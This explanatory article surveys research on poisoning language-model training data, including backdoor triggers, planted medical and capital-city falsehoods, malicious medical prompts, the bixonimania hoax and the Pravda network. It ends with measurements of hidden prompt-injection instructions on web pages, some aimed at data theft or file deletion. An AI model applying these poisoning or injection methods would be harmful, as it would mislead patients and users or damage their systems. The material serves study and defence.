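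This imitation targeted the unwanted behaviour directly, because the researchers knew that it was writing in German. A developer knows to train a model against harmful requests, but would have no reason to train it against a single false claim about a drug. Earlier results also conflict on whether backdoors survive later training. Souly and colleagues cite work by Zhang and colleagues, in which backdoors that produced gibberish survived but those that unlocked harmful answers mostly did not. They also cite work by Hubinger and colleagues, in which backdoors lasted better in larger models but were not introduced during pretraining.

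Souly and colleagues say they have not demonstrated a complete attack, from planted documents to a finished assistant. They tested no model above 13 billion parameters, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The study also did not test false beliefs in models, which can affect answers without any trigger.

### Medical misinformation in the Pile

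In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues planted false claims in training data without using a trigger. They generated 150,000 false medical articles in 24 hours, according to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. In one test, they replaced 1 million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation, and harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8%. The attack used eight times as many documents as the gibberish backdoor needed.

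Getting the articles into a real dataset would be harder than writing them. Alber and colleagues' supplement shows that most mentions of medical concepts in the Pile come from PubMed, a collection of biomedical papers and abstracts that the public cannot freely edit. An attacker could more easily publish elsewhere on the web.

As in the study by Yang and colleagues, standard exams did not expose the poisoned models. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, which discusses the study, notes that corrupted models could still score well on common benchmarks and argues that developers should not use these scores as their main measure of safety. A medical exam covers so many subjects that a model can learn false claims about one of them and lose very few marks.

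In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained a model on text that put the spleen on the wrong side of the body. The model then preferred the wrong location in all 12 of their own test questions. They also gave it MMLU, a widely used exam with 14,042 questions. Only six mention the spleen and only two ask where it is, and the model answered both correctly. The error didn't show up on the exam partly because MMLU hardly covers the spleen, and partly because the model could prefer the wrong location in one form of question and still pick the right option in another.

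Alber and colleagues proposed checking the medical statements in a model's answers against a knowledge graph, instead of relying on exams. A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as links between items, such as a drug and a disease it treats. Poisoned training data cannot change these links, because they are not part of the model. But the check depends on what the database covers. If the database had no entry for Tarvoxil, the check could neither confirm nor contradict a claim that the drug is safe with blood-pressure tablets.

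### From a false fact to a later choice

Most poisoning studies test a model only by asking it about the planted fact. But people also use models for summaries and decisions in which the fact is one of several inputs. Tian and Rizoiu tested whether a model that has learned a false fact also acts on it.

In one experiment, researchers continued training eight open models on short statements about capital cities. For certain target countries, they added 1,000 statements that named a false capital, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". The training text contained no trigger and no hint of the later test.

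The control was a second copy of each model, trained on the same number of statements in the same positions, but with the true capitals. It separates the effect of the false content from the effect of extra training, which can damage a model even if every word is true. In one experiment, the MMLU score of Qwen3.5-9B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, fell from 77.35% to 72.97% after training on a false capital, and to 73.28% after training on the true one. The false content therefore accounted for only about 0.3 points of the 4.4-point drop, which is within the margin of error.

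Poor training data can harm a model even when all of it is true. After training on true statements, Llama-3.1-8B answered every direct question about capitals correctly, but when Tian and Rizoiu asked it to choose between two options, it repeated a passage from its training text on all 768 prompts. They think it had overfitted, meaning it had memorised a small, repetitive set of texts at the expense of other abilities.

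The main test was a guessing game with a board of eight cities, including the true capital and the false one. The model did not see the board. It judged seven statements, such as that the capital of France is one of four named cities, and a fixed rule used its answers to pick a city.

Each city on the board has its own pattern of seven yes-or-no answers, and any two patterns differ in exactly four places. The rule picks the city whose pattern is closest to the model's answers, so a single wrong answer cannot change the result. For the rule to pick the false capital over the true one, at least three of the four answers that distinguish them must match the false capital's pattern, or two if the tie-break favours it. Because the rule never changes, any difference in results between the two copies of a model must come from their answers.

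In the table, the "direct test" column shows how often the copy trained on false data gave the false capital a higher probability than the true one as the end of a sentence. Each of the other columns gives two figures, the first for the copy trained on true data and the second for the copy trained on false data.

| Model | False capital preferred in direct test | False capital picked in game | Correct picks in game |
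|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% / 21.3% | 56.5% / 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100.0% | 1.6% / 5.6% | 88.7% / 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2% | 1.8% / 4.9% | 91.4% / 87.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% / 2.7% | 99.4% / 96.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4% | 2.4% / 6.8% | 84.7% / 79.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% / 2.8% | 95.8% / 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% / 13.4% | 88.1% / 61.7% |
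| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6% / 6.4% | 84.2% / 78.9% |

The models almost always preferred the false capital in the direct test, but false training made them pick it only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often in the game. The rule's tolerance for single errors explains only part of this gap. On a single question that separated the two capitals, Qwen2.5-0.5B favoured the false side on 42.4% of boards after false training and on 27% to 29% after true training. Another likely reason is that the direct test resembled the training sentences, while the game used a different kind of question.

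The direct test also missed some of the damage. With 500 false statements per country instead of 1,000, the two smallest Qwen models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, so an auditor using this test would have passed those facts. Yet in the smallest model, those facts accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which false training changed a correct pick to the false capital.

Training on false data also caused errors other than choosing the false capital. Gemma's accuracy fell by 26.4 points, but it chose the false capital only 10.3 points more often. When some of a model's answers fit the true capital and others fit the false one, the answers as a whole can match a third city most closely. Someone checking only for the planted falsehood would miss these errors.

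The format of a request can also lead a model to use a false fact from its training data. Tian and Rizoiu asked three poisoned copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B for facts about a country's capital, such as the currency used there. When asked for only the answer, the models gave a fact that belonged to the false city in 1 of 231 cases. When they had to name the capital first, they did so in 63 cases. One model correctly gave the Chilean peso for Chile when asked for only the answer, but wrote Berlin and then the euro when it had to name the capital first.

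### Differences between Qwen, Gemma and Llama

The models in the table differ in size and earlier training, so the experiment cannot support a ranking in which Gemma is easy to mislead and Llama-3.1-8B is resistant. Size alone seems to matter within the Qwen2.5 family. Training on false data raised how often Qwen2.5-0.5B picked the false capital by 14.4 points, but the increase was only 4.0 and 3.1 points in the two larger versions.

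The way researchers ask and score questions can also create an apparent difference between models. In a smaller test with 128 false statements per country, Tian and Rizoiu asked Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B to name 12 capitals. When they accepted only a bare city name, Llama gave the false capital once and Gemma 11 times. When they also accepted full sentences, the counts were 6 and 12. When they asked for a sentence instead, both models gave the false capital 11 times.

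The false capitals may also explain less of Gemma's poor results in the game than they seem to. In the same smaller test, Gemma chose the false capital in 26 of its 95 wrong picks after false training and in 8 of its 32 wrong picks after true training, about a quarter in both cases. This looks more like general damage to the skill the game requires than a firm belief in the wrong city.

The eight models were also exposed to far more false text than they would be in ordinary pretraining. In the runs with the two smallest Qwen models, false statements made up about 35% of the training tokens, compared with 0.001% in the vaccine test. The game shows what can happen after a model learns a falsehood, but it gives little evidence of how easily a model picks one up from the web.

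### False posts that nobody wrote for a model

False claims posted online usually count as contamination, because most people who post them are not trying to influence a language model. Tian and Rizoiu tested an example of this using real Facebook posts about Australia's bushfires.

In January 2020, the posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The police had actually taken legal action of some kind against 183 people, and had charged 24 with lighting fires deliberately. Tian and Rizoiu trained a small Qwen model on data that included the false posts, corrected versions of them or neutral text, with three runs of each. The false posts made up 1.76% of the training tokens. The researchers then gave each model 12 requests, such as one for a public briefing on the fires. Ten of the requests did not mention arson.

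The models trained on the false posts claimed arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 for those trained on corrected posts and 1 of 36 for those trained on neutral text. Only 7 of the 15 false answers used the number 183, while others reported 13, 18 or 133 arrests. A search for "183" would therefore have missed more than half of the false answers.

To find out which part of the posts was responsible, the researchers wrote new passages that changed either the number or the wording. When a passage gave the correct number, 24, but described arrests for arson, 58.3% of the models' answers contained the claim about arson arrests. When it gave 183 but correctly described charges, none of the answers contained that claim, although 41.7% repeated the number. These percentages are rough because there were only 12 answers per version, but the difference between the wordings appeared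 in all three runs.

They also tested decisions that depend on the number. They asked how many people the police had charged and checked whether the reply was above 50 or above 100. As training went on, the number of replies that said 183 fell from 22 of 48 to 3, but wrong decisions rose from 78 to 86 out of 96, often because the models now said 133. The false posts caused only part of this, since models trained on neutral text also ended with 68 wrong decisions out of 96.

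### Training on the correct facts

A developer who finds that a model has learned a false fact might try to correct it with further training. Tian and Rizoiu first tested this with text that left out the affected countries, and the number of prompts that the models answered with a false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Clean training had weakened the language backdoor in Pythia, but it did not remove the false facts in this experiment.

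The researchers then trained the models on the true capitals. In the version where false statements had earlier replaced the true ones, the corrected models preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, which would satisfy most auditors. But in the game they picked the right city on only 10.8% of boards, slightly worse than a random choice among eight cities (12.5%). Their accuracy had been above 80% before the correction. Models that had no false training but went through the same correction scored 88.4%.

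The corrected models rarely picked the false capital, but their answers to the game's questions had become close to random. The study does not explain why. The finding comes from three runs of one small model, and the damage was much milder when the false statements had appeared alongside true ones instead of replacing them. In that case, accuracy fell from 88.8% before correction to 82.7% after. Still, a developer who corrects a false fact and checks only that fact could release a model that is worse at using the fact than it was before the correction.

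### The two routes on the same tasks

Yang and colleagues compared malicious prompts with poisoned fine-tuning as ways to make models recommend dangerous drug combinations, advise against COVID-19 vaccination and order unnecessary scans. They used malicious prompts to generate harmful answers about 1,000 hospital patients, fine-tuned models on those answers and tested both attacks on 200 other patients.

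The two attacks require different kinds of access. In the first, someone who runs a medical app changes the hidden instructions that the app adds to each user's question. In the second, someone fine-tunes a model and distributes it. The table shows some of the results.

| Model and outcome | Normal prompt | Malicious prompt | Clean fine-tuning | Poisoned fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, vaccine recommended | 88.1% | 6.5% | 99.5% | 20.4% |
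| GPT-4, vaccine recommended | 100.0% | 4.0% | 99.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-2 70B, vaccine recommended | 8.0% | 0.5% | 86.6% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4, dangerous drugs | 0.5% | 80.6% | 1.0% | 77.1% |
| Llama-3.3 70B, dangerous drugs | 3.0% | 86.0% | 5.5% | 94.5% |

Neither the malicious prompt nor poisoned fine-tuning was consistently stronger. With 200 patients, a rate near 80% has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so the two results for GPT-4 and dangerous drugs are statistically indistinguishable. The malicious prompt affected GPT-4o's vaccine advice more, while poisoned fine-tuning affected Llama-3.3's prescriptions slightly more.

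The row for Llama-2 70B shows why each attack needs its own control. The original model recommended the vaccine to 8.0% of patients. Clean fine-tuning raised that rate to 86.6%, while poisoned fine-tuning lowered it to 2.5%. The poisoned model's rate was therefore 84.1 percentage points below that of the clean fine-tuned control, but only 5.5 points below that of the original model.

The attacks also differed in how well they worked on new patients. When Yang and colleagues tested the malicious prompt on case reports taken from research articles, it had only limited success in changing GPT-4's vaccine advice. They had written the prompt for hospital inpatients, and its argument about complications fitted the new cases less well. They suggest that fine-tuning may be the more dependable attack for some tasks. For tools already in use, however, *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications,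 Part II* describes injection through retrieved documents as often the more pressing risk.

As Yang and colleagues replaced more of the fine-tuning data with harmful examples, the models gave harmful advice more often. For CT scans and X-rays, the effect levelled off only when about 75% of the examples were harmful. This seems to conflict with the result for GPT-3.5 Turbo's language backdoor, where 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough, even among 100,000 clean ones.

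The trigger may explain the difference. A model with a backdoor can learn two behaviours, one for inputs with the trigger and one for all others, so clean examples do not contradict the poisoned ones. Without a trigger, a clean example that recommends a vaccine contradicts a poisoned one that advises against it. The results with capital cities fit this explanation. The training data for the two smallest Qwen models retained 465 true statements about each target country. When Tian and Rizoiu added 500 false statements, the models preferred the false capital in 54.5% of direct tests, and with 1,000, they did so in every test.

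None of these experiments varied the numbers of true and false statements independently, so the explanation remains a hypothesis. If it is right, the figure of 250 documents would be a poor guide to how much false text it takes to change a model's answer about a common medicine, because thousands of accurate pages would counteract the false ones. The figure would be a better guide for something that appears nowhere else in the data, such as an invented disease.

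## False material traced from the open web into chatbot answers

In March 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, invented an eye condition called bixonimania and began posting about it online. She had been teaching students how developers build language models. She wanted a case that would let them trace a piece of false information from a web page to a chatbot's answer, she explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. Unlike the researchers who poisoned their own training data, she used the public web and commercial chatbots, so she could not control what happened to the material after she published it.

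She targeted Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of web pages that many developers use to train models. She expected models to give more weight to universities and named researchers than to companies, so she invented a university and a lead author. She also mentioned the condition in blogs, because she thought it would look more credible if it appeared in several places.

### The planted documents

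Bixonimania supposedly turns the eyelids pink after long exposure to blue light from screens. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, Osmanovic Thunström's team published two blog posts on Medium and two preprints, which are papers that researchers post online before peer review.

The first preprint, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), claims that a computer program can detect the condition from photographs with 92% accuracy. The results section calls this impressive because "this entire paper is made up". The paper thanks a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of her laboratory on the USS Enterprise and lists the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation among its funders. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "lying loser".

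The second preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), describes a randomised trial with 50 "made-up individuals" in the group exposed to blue light. It reports a stronger effect in people with skin types Q and Z, although the scale it uses runs only from I to VI. Both preprints define blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which covers green to red. The condition's name is also a clue, since doctors use "mania" for psychiatric conditions, not eye diseases.

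Most of these clues are in the body of the papers. Neither abstract mentions that the condition is invented, and the first has no jokes, so its only clue is the wrong wavelengths. A person or search tool that read only the abstract would therefore miss the clearest warnings. Software that split the full text into passages could also separate the medical claims from the statement that the condition is invented.

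The preprint server also missed the problem. According to its record, it received the first paper, credited to Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues (2024), on 15 April and approved it ten days later.

### Answers in spring 2024

The order of events helps to show which documents could have influenced which answers.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 March 2024 | The first blog post appears on Medium |
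| 13 April 2024 | Microsoft's Copilot describes bixonimania as a rare condition |
| 26 April 2024 | The first preprint goes online |
| 6 May 2024 | The second preprint goes online |
| 27 November 2024 | A dermatology paper cites the second preprint |
| 30 March 2026 | The journal retracts the dermatology paper |
| 7 April 2026 | Nature reports on the experiment |
| 10 April 2026 | The server withdraws the second preprint |

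To Vima's *Πάσχετε από bixonimania;* (2026), a Greek newspaper report, gives the date of Copilot's answer, which called bixonimania "intriguing" and "relatively rare". Smithsonian magazine, citing Nature, reports that in the same month Google's Gemini attributed the condition to excessive blue light and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might mean they had it. Hindustan Times' *Scientifically Speaking* adds that Gemini advised users to see an ophthalmologist and that Perplexity, an AI search engine, put the prevalence at one in 90,000.

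The preprints can't explain Copilot's answer, because the first one went online 13 days after it, although several news accounts suggest that the preprints fooled the chatbots. The blog posts are a possible source of the answer, and Copilot could have found them through Microsoft's search engine, Bing.

Copilot's answer is much less likely to have come from training than from retrieval. Copilot replied only four weeks after the first blog post, and a new model normally takes months to prepare. OpenAI gave December 2023 as the training cut-off for GPT-4 Turbo, its newest model in April 2024, so that model's pretraining could not have included anything about bixonimania. Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment to show how training data reaches users, but retrieval better explains the early answers.

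Copilot could have made up its answer, because a question about bixonimania implies that the condition exists, and the sentence quoted from Copilot contains nothing that would require a source. Gemini's mention of blue light is better evidence that it drew on the false material, because that cause is hard to guess from the name. Perplexity's figure is stronger evidence still, because it matches the abstract of the first preprint. Perplexity may not have used the preprint itself, though, because the first blog post was titled "How many people suffer from Bixonimania?" and the figure may have been online before the preprint.

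ChatGPT's answers are harder to interpret. A user who asks whether her sore eyelids could be bixonimania has supplied the name, and the model can accept it even if it has no other source for it. Smithsonian magazine notes that some of the chatbots' answers were responses to direct questions about bixonimania, and others to questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light. Only the second kind of answer shows that a chatbot introduced the false diagnosis itself.

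A second invented disease that nobody had published anything about would have been a useful control. If the chatbots had still described it as real, the planted documents could not have been the cause. Published accounts of the experiment do not mention such a control. They also report individual answers but not how many questions the team asked, so readers cannot calculate a success rate.

Osmanovic Thunström's description suggests that chatbots rarely named bixonimania in response to ordinary questions about symptoms. When she described pink eyelids, they first suggested conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies. They mentioned bixonimania only after she had ruled these out and said she spent long hours in front of a screen. A real patient might stop asking before that point or never mention blue light.

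Even so, a handful of pages was apparently enough to get the name into the answers, whereas 100 poisoned documents were too few to create a working backdoor in the laboratory experiments on pretraining. The two results are consistent if the chatbots used retrieval, because a search engine needs only one page that matches the question.

The academic format may also have helped. Mahmud Omar of Harvard Medical School, quoted in To Vima, says models are more likely to produce false information when it resembles a medical study than when it resembles a social media post. Osmanovic Thunström had expected some filter to keep out preprints, which she calls academia's tabloids. She did not publish the same claim in different formats and compare the results, so her experiment cannot show how much the format mattered.

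### Changing answers in 2026

By the time Nature reported on the experiment in April 2026, the chatbots' answers no longer matched. Perplexity described bixonimania as an emerging disease, while ChatGPT called it probably made up or fringe, according to Straight Arrow News' *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed*, which draws on Nature. Straight Arrow News then ran its own test on Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT. None mentioned bixonimania when asked about dark circles or sore, itchy eyes, and all three said it was not a real disease when asked about it by name.

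These later answers do not show that the models had become better at recognising fake research. By then, news articles explaining the hoax were online and bixonimania had its own Wikipedia page, so a chatbot that searched the web could have repeated the correction just as it had earlier repeated the claim. Developers may also have changed their search systems or replaced the models, and the test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

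About a month after Nature's report, the Hindustan Times writer asked ChatGPT about bixonimania and got a different kind of answer. ChatGPT did not recognise the word as a standard medical term and suggested that it might be a misspelling, internet slang or a joke. It did not mention the experiment, which a web search would probably have found. Most likely, ChatGPT answered without searching and had little or nothing about bixonimania in its weights, but a single reply cannot establish this.

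If that explanation is right, the model had still not firmly learned about bixonimania two years after it appeared online. The answer would then count against the idea that commercial models had learned about it in training. Someone could test this properly by asking the same model about bixonimania many times with search disabled, then asking about other invented words for comparison.

### From the preprint to a dermatology paper

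The false condition also reached published research. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), published in the peer-reviewed journal Cureus, reports on 250 patients with dark skin around the eyes at a hospital in Haryana, India. Its discussion section describes bixonimania as "an emerging form" of this condition, linked to blue light, says that research on the mechanism is under way and cites the second preprint.

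The claim appears in a passage arguing that screen time makes the condition worse. In the study's own data, patients with mild darkening averaged 3.09 hours of screen time, compared with 6.62 hours for those with severe darkening. But the study had no control group, and this association does not establish that screen time worsened the darkening. The fake trial appeared to supply the missing evidence because it was described as randomly assigning people to blue light and measuring the effect.

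The paper's reference list gives the preprint's full title, including its "r-BS design". The three authors, the reviewers and the editors all missed this or did not question it. Smithsonian magazine concludes that scientists who cited the preprints had not read them. That is plausible, since the methods section mentions made-up participants, but the scientists could also have skimmed it.

Nobody has shown that a chatbot gave Banchhor and colleagues the reference. They could have found it through an ordinary search for blue light and dark circles, and careless citation is much older than chatbots. The case shows that a false document can mislead researchers, but not that it reached them through an AI system.

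Hindustan Times reports that Cureus retracted the paper only after Nature contacted the journal. By then the paper had been available for 16 months. Eleven days after the retraction, the preprint server withdrew the second preprint, credited to Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024), citing "fabricated and non-authentic content". It had been online for nearly two years.

Osmanovic Thunström thinks the citation in the peer-reviewed Cureus paper made models more likely to treat bixonimania as real. This could create a loop in which a false claim enters a paper and the paper then supports the claim in later answers. Showing that the paper influenced later answers would require comparing answers from the same system with and without access to it. The change in answers over time is not enough, because the models and the rest of the web also changed.

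### Vegetative electron microscopy

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" has no scientific meaning, and nobody planted it. Scanning electron microscopy is a real technique, and "vegetative" can describe bacteria that are growing instead of forming spores, but there is no vegetative electron microscope.

Retraction Watch investigated the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" in February 2025 in *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*. According to a copy of the report in the AI Incident Database, a Russian chemist had noticed the phrase in a since-retracted paper in *Environmental Science and Pollution Research*. A Google Scholar search found nearly two dozen articles that contained it or the related "vegetative electron microscope". The senior author of one 2024 article was an editor at the publisher Elsevier. Elsevier told Retraction Watch that it was "content"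 with the wording.

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" may have started as a scanning error. Gizmodo's *A Scanning Error Created a Fake Science Term* describes a 1959 paper on bacterial cell walls, printed in two columns, with "vegetative" in one column and "electron microscopy" at the same height in the other. Software that read straight across the page would have joined them.

The phrase may also have come from a translation error. The Persian words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot, so an author or translator who confused them could turn a correct Persian sentence into the nonsense phrase in English. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, who traced the phrase for The Conversation in 2025, found it in Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019. Those papers predate ChatGPT, so at least some of the early examples can be explained without a chatbot.

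Snoswell and colleagues tested whether models had learned the phrase by giving them passages from the original scanned papers to continue. GPT-3 regularly completed the passages with the nonsense phrase, but the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. They also found the error in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. They compared the models' training data and concluded that GPT-3 had most likely learned the phrase from Common Crawl.

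This is better evidence of training than the bixonimania case offers, because the model did not search the web and the correct continuation of the passage was available for comparison. The evidence that Common Crawl was the source is weaker, because GPT-3 was also much larger than GPT-2 and may have remembered rare phrases better. Training otherwise identical models with and without the scanned papers would settle the question, but outsiders cannot do that with GPT-3.

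The test also does not show where any particular paper got the phrase. Its author might have used a chatbot, copied another paper or made the same translation error. Retraction Watch treats the phrase as a "fingerprint" of paper mills, businesses that produce and sell fake research, but a paper mill could use a language model or copy text from earlier papers. The number of articles containing the phrase therefore does not measure how many errors AI caused.

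Gizmodo, reporting on the work by Snoswell and colleagues, calls the phrase a "digital fossil", an error that is preserved in training data and reappears in later output. The phrase is easy to find because its words make no sense together. If the scanning software had changed a dose from 5 to 50 milligrams, a model might have learned that error too, but nobody could have searched for it without already knowing it was there.

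### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Russian social media channels in many languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, estimated in February 2025 that the network was publishing at least 3.6 million articles a year. The sites had few human readers and were hard to use, so the group suggested that they might be meant to get propaganda into the training data of language models, a practice it called "LLM grooming".

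A month later, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked 10 chatbots about 15 of the false claims that the network had spread. It asked about each claim in three ways: with a neutral question, with a question that assumed the claim was true, and with a question written as if by someone who wanted to produce disinformation. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 33.55% of the 450 answers, debunked it in 48.22% and gave no information in 18.22%.

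That rate doesn't measure the network's influence on chatbots, because the network mostly copies its material and other sites had published many of the same claims. About 151 answers repeated a false claim, but NewsGuard found links to the network's articles in only 56 answers, so at least 95 of the false answers contained no such link. In those cases, the model might have learned the claim in training, found it on another site or accepted it from the question. The overall rate is also a poor estimate of how often ordinary users would receive false claims, because two thirds of the questions assumed the claim was true or asked for help spreading it.

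Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, August 2025). They tested four chatbots and found that 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked websites. Most answers that referred to these sites described the claims as unverified or disputed. The researchers argued that the references came mainly from data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little.

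The two audits used different chatbots, questions and scoring rules, and NewsGuard deliberately selected claims that the network had promoted, so the gap between 33.55% and 5% does not mean that either audit was wrong. NewsGuard's questions are more useful for finding weaknesses, but the lower figure may be closer to what someone with a neutral question would see. Neither sample represents the questions people normally ask.

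The dispute about causes matters more than the difference in rates. If the volume of articles influences models, chatbots should sometimes repeat the network's claims even on subjects with plenty of accurate coverage. If data voids are the cause, the claims should appear mainly when a search finds little else, and should become rarer once reliable outlets cover them. Researchers could test this by asking chatbots the same questions before and after a fact-check appears, with similar unchecked claims as a comparison.

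Both explanations can be true. A propaganda network may deliberately publish on subjects that other outlets ignore, or produce so many versions of a claim that some match unusual questions. Bixonimania was a data void that somebody created and filled on purpose. A data void can explain why a false page reaches the top of the search results, but its publisher may still have intended to influence chatbots.

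Blocking the network's addresses would keep its own articles out of search results. Publishing accurate articles would help fill a data void, although fact-checkers cannot anticipate every false claim.

In a broader NewsGuard audit in August 2025, ten leading chatbots repeated false news claims in 35% of answers, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard attributed the change partly to chatbots searching the web instead of declining to discuss recent events. The audit covered false claims in general, so it does not measure the effect of the Pravda network, and the models it tested are no longer current.

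### Telling training from retrieval

When a chatbot repeats a claim from a website, an outsider usually cannot tell whether the model learned it in training or retrieved the page while answering. Links in the answer help but aren't proof, because a model can cite a page for a claim it already learned in training, and a product can use search results without showing all of them.

The most direct way to test whether search causes a model's false answers is to ask it the same questions with search on and off. Suppose an assistant says that the fictional painkiller Tarvoxil is safe with blood-pressure tablets in 40 of 100 answers with search and 2 of 100 without it. This would suggest that search caused most of the errors. If the assistant gave the false answer 40 times both with and without search, search would not be the main cause, but the model might still be guessing. Asking about a second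 invented drug that no planted pages mention would show how often it guesses.

The researcher needs control over the system for this comparison, because a chatbot's public website may search automatically, use notes from earlier conversations or switch models for some questions. Developers often sell access to a model through a programming interface, where a researcher can choose the exact version and leave out the search tool. The results apply to that model, but the company's consumer product may behave differently.

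Training cut-off dates can rule out training as the route from a web page to a chatbot's answer. If the page appeared after the model's last training, its text cannot be in the weights. This is why the dates are so informative in the bixonimania case. A page that appeared before the cut-off could have reached the answer by either route, because chatbots can also retrieve older pages. The cut-off dates that companies publish may also cover only pretraining, even if fine-tuning added newer text.

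Researchers can search a model's training data when the developer publishes it. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for its OLMo models and offers a tool, OLMoTrace, that finds passages in the data matching a model's answer word for word. If a search for "bixonimania" found nothing in a model's complete training data, the model could not have learned the word there. Finding the word would show only that the model could have learned it there.

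Outsiders cannot search the training data of most commercial models, so they can only search Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A researcher can check whether a page was in the Common Crawl archive from a given date. But a developer may have filtered that page out, used an earlier archive or obtained the same text from another site.

A distinctive error can help show how false material reached a chatbot's answer. Perplexity's figure of one in 90,000 was useful because it had no source outside the hoax. Researchers could publish harmless false facts with a different number on each page. Some companies use separate crawlers for training and search and let website owners block either one. If one page allowed only the training crawler and another only the search crawler, the number in the chatbot's answer would suggest whether the false fact came through training or search. The test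 would be unreliable if other sites copied the pages or a crawler ignored the block.

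## How often hidden instructions are found on web pages, in résumés and in product buttons

Some people hide instructions for AI systems in web pages, job applications and links. The pages about bixonimania made false claims but contained no such instructions. Several teams have counted these hidden instructions, which is a first step towards estimating how many people they could affect.

### Google's scan of the public web

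Google ran its 2026 sweep on Common Crawl, the archive that Osmanovic Thunström had hoped to reach with her invented disease. Common Crawl publishes a snapshot of 2 to 3 billion pages each month, mostly static pages such as blogs and forums. It leaves out most social media because it skips sites that require a login or forbid crawlers.

Software first searched for common phrases such as "if you are an AI". Google's Gemini model then classified each suspicious passage by whether it fitted the rest of its page, and people checked the results. The last two steps were necessary because most of the matching pages were research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection.

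Many of the genuine instructions were pranks, such as an invisible line telling AI agents to change their tone. Some site owners asked assistants to add useful context to their summaries. Businesses told assistants to promote them over competitors, and one such instruction seemed to come from an automated marketing tool. Other site owners told AI agents to stay away, and one lured them to a page that never finishes loading, perhaps to waste their operators' computing power.

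Google labelled two groups of hidden instructions malicious: a small number of attempts to steal data, and commands to delete all the files on the computer of anyone whose assistant reads the page. Its example of attempted data theft was a site author's experiment, and it thought the deletion command it examined was unlikely to work. It found little sign of the advanced methods that security researchers had already published.

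The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google does not say how many cases there were in November. A 32% increase could be a rise from 25 pages to 33, which could easily be chance, or from 25,000 to 33,000, which would be hard to dismiss.

The 32% rise could also reflect a larger archive. If Google counted affected pages rather than their share of the archive, a snapshot that grew from 2 billion to 2.64 billion pages would produce the same rise even if malicious instructions had become no more common. It is also unclear which instructions the figure covers, since Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* includes search manipulation and deterrence of AI agents among malicious instructions.

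### A count with a known base

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) provides the base count that Google's report lacks. The researchers searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, or 1.2 billion pages from 24.8 million sites, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. They found 27,860 matches and, after grouping similar ones and reviewing them, accepted 12,075 as real instructions to AI systems.

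Those instructions were on 9,676 pages, about eight in every million. They came from only 285 sites, or one in 87,000, so a single site can change the page count a lot. In the study's wider collection, one site had put the same instruction on 548 pages.

Site operators had placed 80.6% of the instructions. More than half of these were in HTTP headers, which a web server sends ahead of a page and a browser does not display. Another 17.6% of the instructions were in material that other people supply to a site, such as job advertisements, and only 1.8% were in comments and similar posts by users.

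To learn more about the instructions, Khodayari and colleagues added 3,312 from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines. They searched for the phrases directly, so the extra cases can't be used to estimate how common such instructions are. The table shows the aims of all 15,387 instructions, some of which have several.

| Aim | Instructions | Sites | What the writer could gain |
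|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt AI systems, mostly by asking for nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 | Useless output for whoever is copying the site |
| Protect personal or copyrighted text | 4,093 | 1,795 | Less reuse of the text by AI systems |
| Identify AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 | A way to spot automated accounts or applicants |
| Replace the task, purpose unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Unknown |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 | Better reviews, more citations or a job |
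| Steal data | 13 | 10 | Secrets or a system's private instructions |

The promotional instructions, about a tenth of the collection, are the most likely to mislead someone who asks an assistant for advice. The most common wording was an instruction to return random numbers. A person who received these instead of a summary would notice that something had gone wrong.

At least 87% of the instructions were invisible to an ordinary visitor. Many were in headers, comments in the page's code or data meant for search engines. Others were in the page itself, but written in tiny letters, coloured to match the background or placed underneath another element.

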